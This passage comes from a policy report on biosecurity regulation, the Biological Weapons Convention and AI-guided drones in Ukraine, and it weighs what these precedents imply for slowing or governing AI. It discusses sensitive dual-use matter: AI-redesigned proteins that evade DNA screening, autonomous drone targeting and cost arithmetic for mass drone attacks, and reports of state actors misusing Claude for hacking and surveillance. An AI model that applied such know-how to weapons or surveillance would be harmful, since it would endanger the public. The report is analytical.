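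Each way around screening requires more skill, more money or more contact with people who might report the attacker. The lone amateur whom Amodei worries about most has little of any of these. Screening is probably most effective against such people and least effective against trained groups, which current AI models generally seem to help most. Gronvall regards screening as one measure among several and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

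The pace of AI matters most for the lists of known threats, because most screening tools check whether an order resembles something on them. Gammack warns that AI can help people design sequences with a dangerous function that look less and less like anything in nature. In a 2025 study in *Science*, which the Arms Control Association describes, some screening tools missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins until developers updated the tools.

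A sequence that screening software misses is not always dangerous, because the redesigned protein may not work. NIST, Microsoft and Twist Bioscience tested this using harmless proteins as stand-ins. AI tools produced versions with a predicted shape similar to the original's, but these versions did not necessarily keep its function. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but better design tools would presumably succeed more often.

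Gammack wants screening tools to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with a list. To build such tools, developers need laboratory measurements of which designs work. NIST has shown that these can be made quickly. In just over two months, it and two partners measured the activity of about 40,000 enzymes that had been designed with AI, again for research and not as threats. The rules change more slowly. The White House policy requires a review at least every four years, NTI recommends one every two years, and California's law sets no schedule.

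## US laboratory rules and the pause on funding risky virus research

Screening DNA orders cannot stop someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or repeating a dangerous published experiment. To reduce both risks, the United States restricts who may handle certain pathogens, and from 2014 to 2017 it withheld funding from some virus research.

### Who may handle dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by pretending to run a laboratory. The supplier grew suspicious, and the police recovered the vials unopened (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). No law prohibited Harris from having plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

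Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) if they shipped or received one, but not if they only kept one. This gap became obvious in 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the bacterium, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

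The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from having select agents. A 2002 law on bioterrorism required laboratories that possessed or used these agents to register, let the government inspect the laboratories, and made security checks mandatory for everyone with access to the agents. By the end of 2012 the government had registered over 400 facilities and approved more than 13,000 people for access.

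These checks work best against outsiders like Harris. The spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the attacker may well have had legitimate access. The government later tightened the rules for the 13 agents it considered most dangerous, and laboratories must now keep assessing the staff who handle them.

### What the rules did to research

In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 law, using papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a control. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly, although the researchers had expected to find damage, and more scientists and institutions joined the field. Research funding also increased greatly after the attacks of 2001, and the field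 produced fewer papers per dollar than before. The first two columns below give the figures Morse reports from the study, and the third is calculated from them.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

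Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But unregulated research on *Klebsiella* had become more expensive too, and after adjusting for that increase, the cost rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The same rules applied to both, so something else must explain the difference. Morse, who worked on the original rules at the CDC, points out that the study did not consider the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The sudden increase in funding may also have lowered efficiency, since a new research group has to hire and train people before it publishes anything.

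The rules clearly caused some of the cost, though. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, about spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. They also had to record exact volumes when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said that clearance for its most secure laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained for it. Hensley's group had been waiting nine months for a sample of a virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The group was working on treatments, so that kind of delay harms defenders.

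The effect on collaboration was mixed. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues about Ebola but fewer about anthrax. The anthrax decline was in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, although the rules should have hindered that work least. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited international collaboration in general, but the Ebola figures don't support such a broad claim.

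### Whether attacks became less likely

Dias and colleagues could count papers and dollars, but not any attacks the rules prevented. The available security data are encouraging but inconclusive. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and no reports of theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments went missing, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had accidentally destroyed it. But there seems to be no comparable record from before 2002, so these figures do not show whether theft became rarer.

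Serious biological attacks are so rare that even a long period without one is weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose that without the rules there would be one attack every 20 years on average. The chance of a decade with no attack would then be about 61 percent, compared with 78 percent if the rules halved the danger. These rates are invented, but they show why it would be hard to tell from ten years without an attack whether a policy was very effective or useless.

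The rules are also limited because many select agents occur in nature, so a trained person might not need a laboratory's stock. Controlling existing samples matters most for pathogens that no longer circulate, such as smallpox. Still, in one survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of scientists who work with select agents agreed that these agents needed regulation, and respondents rated the security check as its most effective part. Their opinion carries some weight because they know how easily someone could misuse their materials, but they also lack direct evidence of attacks that the rules prevented.

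### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011 two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) caused alarm by studying how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air between mammals. Supporters say such research helps scientists recognise dangerous changes in natural viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a modified virus could escape, or that an attacker could use the published results. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some of these experiments and urged scientists who already had federal money for them to pause their work.

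The pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Selgelid quotes the White House's test, which was whether scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to make a virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, "via the respiratory route". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. A shorter briefing by the same agency (2025) counts 18 affected projects and contracts, 7 of which later received exemptions, leaving 11. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, so even the figure of 11 slightly overstates the restriction.

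During the pause, the government decided how to review such work. Its biosecurity advisory board published recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. Officials took another 19 months to turn the advice into rules. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the Department of Health and Human Services published its review framework. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an independent panel would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of a proposal before the department decided whether to fund it. No other federal agency set up such a process.

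The pause therefore produced a better but limited procedure and delayed a few experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists planned to resume their work, and that the new framework did not settle how they should publish risky findings. That omission matters for misuse because attackers can obtain a published method however safely the original laboratory worked.

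It is unclear whether the pause pushed any research abroad or into private laboratories. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where the pause did not apply. But much of that research probably does not involve making viruses more dangerous. The pause also halted only 11 projects, so it would be hard to detect if a few had moved.

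Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which often comes up in debates about the pause, modified a bat coronavirus with NIH money and published the results in 2016, while the pause was in effect. NIH was paying for the work, so the pause had not driven it overseas. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside the pause. Defenders of that decision point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, while critics think the pause should have covered the project. The disagreement shows that what a narrow pause covers depends heavily on its definition and on who applies it.

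### The 2025 order and the second pause

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined its separate rules for gain-of-function work and for other research with both useful and harmful applications. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed the order that also told officials to revise the DNA-screening framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" abroad where oversight was inadequate, and for a suspension of such funding at home until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy.

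The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat, if serious harm to society could follow. Borderline proposals go to a new independent review body. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

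The policy covers any harmful biological agent instead of a fixed list. This closes gaps like the one in the 2014 pause, which applied to only three kinds of virus, but it also makes the limits harder to predict. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy's reception, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the rules could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice. According to the article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half are on tuberculosis, a surprising target for a policy meant to prevent catastrophe, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warns the policy will hinder the response to future outbreaks,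 and that one of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

The suspension has continued even though the policy has been released. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the flagged projects will stay paused until the agency has its own rules for carrying out the policy. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. As of early December 2026, 19 months after the president's order, NIH does not appear to have published its rules.

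Privately funded research remains the largest gap in the policy. A university that receives federal life-science funding must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow the rules. It states that stopping all such research would take a new law.

### What carries over to AI

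NIH could halt experiments by letter because 14 institutions depended on its money. A government could find the developers of frontier AI models just as easily, since there are only a few, but their money comes from private investment and sales, so withholding research grants would hardly slow them. Conditions on government contracts might have more influence, but a company could refuse the contract, so binding these companies would take a law.

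Funding conditions suit biological design tools better, since universities produce most of them. Yet the July 2026 policy expressly does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor the combination of AI and biology. Exempting computational work spares a great deal of harmless research, but it leaves design tools that are already online available to people outside the American funding system.

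The virus pause was much narrower than a general slowdown of AI would be. It delayed a few dangerous experiments, while defensive work such as vaccine research and disease monitoring mostly continued. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a pause on training models with the most sensitive pathogen data. Slowing all frontier models would delay many more useful applications for the same reduction in biological risk.

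Both pauses were meant to last until officials had written new rules, which both times took far longer than a generation of AI models lasts. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has a fixed end, which protects companies from an indefinite suspension. But it would only be long enough to apply existing tests and standards. If regulators began writing new ones on the first day, they would probably not have a draft by the end of the wait.

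The select agent rules are more useful as a guide to protecting unreleased models. A company can limit how many employees are able to copy a model, check those employees and keep a record of access, much as a laboratory does with anthrax. It can expect these controls to slow its research, and it will have trouble proving that they prevented anything. The controls do not apply to open-weight models.

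## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

A government that wants biological weapons can exempt its own laboratories from the rules that restrain scientists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is meant to restrain governments, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which helped to write it, violated it from the day it took effect in 1975 until the country collapsed.

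### What the convention prohibits and permits

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. They may not make weapons or equipment to deliver such agents, or help anyone else get any of these. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 member states on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of these weapons. The 1972 text does not expressly mention use, but its members agreed in 1996 that it prohibits use too.

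Whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans work with a pathogen depends on the purpose of the work. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but only as much as the test justifies. The treaty has no list of banned agents, so it also covers pathogens that nobody could have foreseen in 1972. But a ban based on purpose makes violations hard to recognise, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment.

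### Why it has no inspectors

Britain, which proposed the treaty, told other governments in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that the accounting methods used for other weapons don't work for living organisms. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium a plant received with what it still has, but bacteria multiply, so a state can grow a stockpile from a sample so small that no one would notice it was gone.

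Accounts differ on how much inspection the British drafts included. Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021) describes on-site inspections that the Soviet Union insisted on removing, whereas UNIDIR describes only substitutes for inspection, such as having the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. Either way, the United States and the Soviet Union weakened the draft in private talks in 1971. According to *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001), President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger prioritised finishing quickly so that they could conclude a nuclear arms agreement. Cross (2021) adds that American officials doubted the Soviet Union would accept any inspections on its territory. The American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

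A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Sweden and other states tried to exempt fact-finding from the veto but failed. No member used the procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and the Council declined to investigate.

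### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, as diplomats finished the treaty, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that it had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if a major war seemed likely. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of that history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the total workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

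The programme had serious military weaknesses. Its scientists spent years on genetic engineering, yet in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of traditional strains. The aircraft meant to deliver them could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Defectors described the form of anthrax caught by inhaling spores, so American officials found this account implausible and asked for explanations under the convention's consultation clause. Sims faults the officials for not calling a meeting of experts from all member states, a procedure members had agreed on in 1980.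 The matter remained in dispute for over a decade, even though the accident had killed dozens of people in a large city. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues could map the victims only after the Soviet collapse, and they found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

People who had worked in the programme revealed far more. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan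 Alibekov, defected to the United States the same year.

In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its biological sites, in return for visits to theirs. The arrangement broke down after three rounds of visits, and Russia never opened three military laboratories that had been part of the programme. They were still closed in 2014, when Leitenberg told Congress that nobody outside Russia knew when, or whether, the work had ended.

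### Why most states have no biological weapons

The United States had ended its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpile by 1972, three years before the treaty took effect. Britain had stopped in 1956. UNIDIR counts about 25 states that probably had a programme in the past century, most of them small, crude and short-lived. In 2019 it knew of no independently verified public evidence that any state still had one, though the US government has since accused Russia and North Korea of having one.

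This is a good record for a treaty without inspectors, but biological weapons are also of little use to most armies. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. Japan's army spread plague and cholera in China during the Second World War and reportedly made many of its own soldiers ill. Britain's government reasoned that biological weapons added nothing to the power of nuclear ones. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), an article for a Washington policy institute, describes them as "easy to create, but hard to use". The failures of the Aum Shinrikyo cult suggest that creating them is harder than this implies, but the difficulty of using them explains much of why states have held back.

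A government with no use for biological weapons would probably not build them even without a treaty, so we can learn little about the convention's effect by counting the states that haven't built them. We also learn little by comparing members with non-members, because only eight states are outside the convention and governments choose whether to join. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it built its biological weapons in the 1980s, and a government that already wanted such weapons had reason to stay out.

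The Soviet case shows that the convention could not stop a powerful government that saw a use for biological weapons. But the convention forced the Soviet government to hide its programme and lie about it, and gave other countries grounds to demand that the programme end. It also requires members to prohibit biological weapons at home, which is the provision most relevant to private attackers.

AI could weaken the military reasons for restraint. Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use. But a state that could use AI to predict how a pathogen would spread, or to vaccinate its own people first, would have less to fear from using it. The convention would then have to hold back governments that have so far seldom needed it to restrain them.

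### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Members declare their stockpiles, and inspectors verify their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has done so.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that November. In September 2017, inspectors had confirmed that Russia's own declared stockpile was gone. Six months later, attackers in England used Novichok, a Russian nerve agent, against a former spy. Asharq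 Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain has sanctioned seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Chemical weapons inspections led to the removal of very large arsenals, but they missed or could not prevent small hidden supplies. The biological convention has no way to confirm that a country has removed its arsenal. In Syria, inspections also produced credible findings about who was responsible for chemical attacks, but punishing the culprit still depended on governments, including one with a veto in the UN Security Council.

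### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s, government experts assessed 21 ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could work. Negotiators then drafted a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Supporters of the protocol replied that its weaknesses resulted largely from earlier American demands.

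The remaining measure is a yearly exchange of forms about defence programmes, high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Up to 2018, no more than about half of the members submitted the forms in any year.

In December 2023 a working group of member states began to discuss verification seriously again. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) points to tools that were not available in 2001, including public data and microbial forensics, which can help trace where a germ came from. But UNIDIR (2023) reports that the members do not agree on what verification means, and the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016) warns that no system could give yes-or-no answers. A proposal from the International Science Council (2025) would at least settle in advance which kinds of event should trigger an investigation.

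President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work. AI could search scientific papers, purchases and satellite images for inconsistencies with a country's declarations, but it could not monitor work inside a closed military laboratory. Governments that distrust American inspectors would presumably also distrust the system if the United States supplied it.

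The working group has been preparing recommendations in seven areas. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August the group made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over export controls on biological materials and technology. The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. Delegates hope to agree on a report for the convention's review conference in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification" among the subjects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the session that AI and biotechnology were making biological destruction more accessible. The proposed mechanism would help governments assess such advances but would not restrict AI.

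### What this implies for agreements on AI

An agreement to slow AI could be easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention if it limited something physical, such as the chips used to train frontier models. An agreement that prohibited only harmful purposes would have the same main difficulty as the convention.

| Activity | What outsiders could observe | What a government could hide |
|---|---|---|
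| Training a frontier model | Chip purchases, large data centres and their power use | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Making training more efficient | Published research | Unpublished methods, which reduce the chips needed |
| Adapting an existing model for weapons work | Very little | Nearly everything, since it needs few chips |

Biopreparat's civilian status is a warning about the first row, because an ordinary commercial data centre would make equally good cover. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Defectors could again be important, and a government could help them by protecting employees who report violations.

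AI companies can see what people ask their models, a source of information that biological inspectors never had. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes how Anthropic tried to judge users' intent from the pathogen involved, the users' institutions and any attempts to hide their identities. Anthropic's safeguards still let through some help that could have contributed to a weapon, because the research was about weakening a pathogen. A government that runs its own model would not have to show its requests to anyone.

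Suspicion alone can end an agreement. Let q be the probability that a rival is secretly cheating, L the loss from keeping one's promise while the rival cheats, and C the cost of breaking the promise oneself. In a simple model, a government keeps its promise as long as

q × L < C

L was small for the United States in the case of biological weapons because the country had nuclear weapons and little use for germs. It did not restart its offensive programme after Sverdlovsk, or even after Yeltsin's admission. Many American officials think that falling behind in AI would be far worse. If L were five times C, a suspicion above 20 percent would be enough to end restraint, and if L were 50 times C, the threshold would be 2 percent. These ratios are invented, but they show why an AI agreement would probably need much better verification than the biological convention has. A country that could quickly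 regain a lost lead would also have a smaller L and could tolerate more doubt. Parrack believes the United States could do this with its advantage in chips.

After 1969, an American double agent falsely told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. According to the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their history that this deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In his later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if it influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it violated the treaty. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly prove that its programme was over.

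NTI sees a similar danger today. If the United States tries to keep China from catching up in AI, Chinese leaders may suspect American intentions in biology as well, and prepare accordingly. Lewis doubts that China or Russia is ready for serious talks, and recalls that in conventional arms talks, China used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A cap on AI computing power set just above what China has would likewise bind only the United States.

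## AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine

Most armies have little use for biological weapons, but both sides in Ukraine rely on drones. They launch thousands a day, according to *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Few specific rules limit how autonomous these drones may become, and international talks have produced no binding treaty. The AI law that Russia proposed in March 2026 would exempt defence, as Bondar points out in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a study for the Washington research institute CSIS.

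### Why jamming leads to onboard guidance

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The pilot receives the video over one radio signal and sends commands over another. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025, came away disillusioned because jamming affected the drones so badly.

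A drone can avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight reduces its payload and range. Alternatively, an onboard computer can take over when the signal fails. Bondar reports that Russian V2U attack drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, but those intercepted that October and November had no communication equipment. The later drones therefore operate without any link that jamming could cut, but nobody can recall them.

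### What the drones do without a pilot

People use "autonomous" for three different functions, which leave very different decisions to a human.

| Function | What a person still decides | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | Where to go and what to attack | Documented on the V2U |
| Following a target that a person chose | What to attack | Documented in large numbers on both sides |
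| Choosing the target | When and where to launch | Likely on the V2U; one unconfirmed Ukrainian test |

Following a chosen target is the best documented of the three. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. Axe reports that this guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, when the longer-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

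Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, works in a similar way. The operator selects a target, and the software tracks a moving patch of the image that stands out from its background. The software does not identify whether the patch is a tank or a bus. If the signal fails, the drone continues its attack, and the operator can no longer correct a mistake.

The evidence that drones choose their own targets is weaker. In 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. By April 2026, Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely" used one, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists had found that recent V2Us carried a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but nothing that would let an operator control them.

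Bondar also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. The later drones without modems are stronger evidence of autonomy.

The evidence from Ukraine is a single claim by a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, reported in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He said that in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially it has no weapons that choose their own targets.

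### Numbers, cost and hit rates

There appears to be no public count of AI-guided drones in use in 2026. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 of them, or 0.5 percent of its drones. According to the article, Ukraine wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025, which would have meant about a million AI-guided drones. Ukraine probably fell short, since Reuters reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew most drones. One Ukrainian supplier, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026.

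Bondar cites reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet. All the mass-produced Molniya models have basic AI guidance. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Estimates for the Lancet are around $50,000. An AI guidance module from the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law reportedly costs about $50.

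The best-known hit rates also come from CSIS. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that AI guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about seven unguided drones per hit, or one or two guided ones.

CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. Nobody randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to comparable targets, and the best units may have received the guided drones first. CSIS describes the improvement as three- or fourfold, which fits only the smallest improvements its own ranges allow, since a rise from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold. Guidance almost certainly helps a great deal, but the exact figures are uncertain.

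### Which AI matters

Slowing frontier AI would hardly affect the software that flies these drones. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an image-recognition network that its developers released publicly in 2020, on a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. Training the largest standard version of YOLOv5 takes roughly

200 billion operations per image × 118,000 images × 300 passes × 3 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

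where the factor of 3 allows for the extra calculations by which a network learns. That is about 500,000 times less than the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

Frontier models matter more for writing new guidance software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several models on programming a simulated drone to hit a vehicle that an operator had already marked. Each model had 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each launch. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

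| Simulated target | Hits, Claude Opus 5 | Hits, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle in a bright colour | 80% | 15% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Average of all nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |

A slowdown in frontier AI could therefore delay groups that have no engineers able to write such code. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on detecting misuse, said in September that models had been noticeably worse a year earlier at improving drone or missile software. Russia and Ukraine, however, already have engineers with combat experience and can also steal software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, apparently linked to the Russian state, who used Claude in their operations and stole the complete development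 kit for a drone's vision system.

Large models could have more effect on planning and on deciding whom to attack. Ukraine already uses AI to help plan combat operations, and its defence ministry wants a single system that recommends decisions to everyone from front-line units to the high command. A Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters that Russia increasingly uses AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make each attack much quicker to prepare. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). None of these accounts identifies the models involved, but Bondar reports that Russia builds government and military applications on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

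The best-documented case of target selection by a large model in 2026 involves surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude in surveillance operations, and that governments used it to choose whom to watch. In Mali, one consultant used it to build a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. No known strike followed, but an army also has to find a particular person before it can kill them.

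There is less detail about how militaries use large models in operations. A post on a local American forum, *Anthropic 'a supply chain risk'?*, says US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, but it does not explain what the model did.

Anthropic's tests suggest why armies would want such models. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to link social media accounts and classify their owners. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read the same material. The posts were artificial, so the tests do not show how accurate the model would be with real people. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best closed models on the easier tasks. If a supplier refused to let an army use a closed model for targeting, the army could therefore use Kimi K3 instead.

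### Whether drones could become a means of mass killing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch a very large number of them. An FPV drone needs a pilot for every flight, so a massacre with such drones would need many pilots, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. An attacker whose drones could find their own victims would not need those pilots.

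The scale of such an attack can be estimated roughly:

deaths = drones launched × share that get past defences × share of those that hit × deaths per hit

Suppose half the drones get through, 75 percent of those hit, and each hit kills one person. Killing a million people would then take about 2.7 million drones. They would cost about $800 million at the early Molniya's price of $300 each, or about $13 billion at $5,000 each. These sums are far beyond the means of a lone attacker and nearly all armed groups, but a government could afford them. Ukrainian industry already makes millions of FPV drones a year.

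Logistics are a greater obstacle. If each drone weighed 5 kilograms, 2.7 million of them would weigh over 13,000 tonnes. People would have to assemble, charge and arm them, then move them within range of the victims, which for the battery-powered V2U is only 40 to 60 kilometres. Even at 5,000 launches a day, the attack would last about a year and a half. Autonomy would remove the need for pilots but not for these workers, although they would be further from the killing and might not know its purpose.

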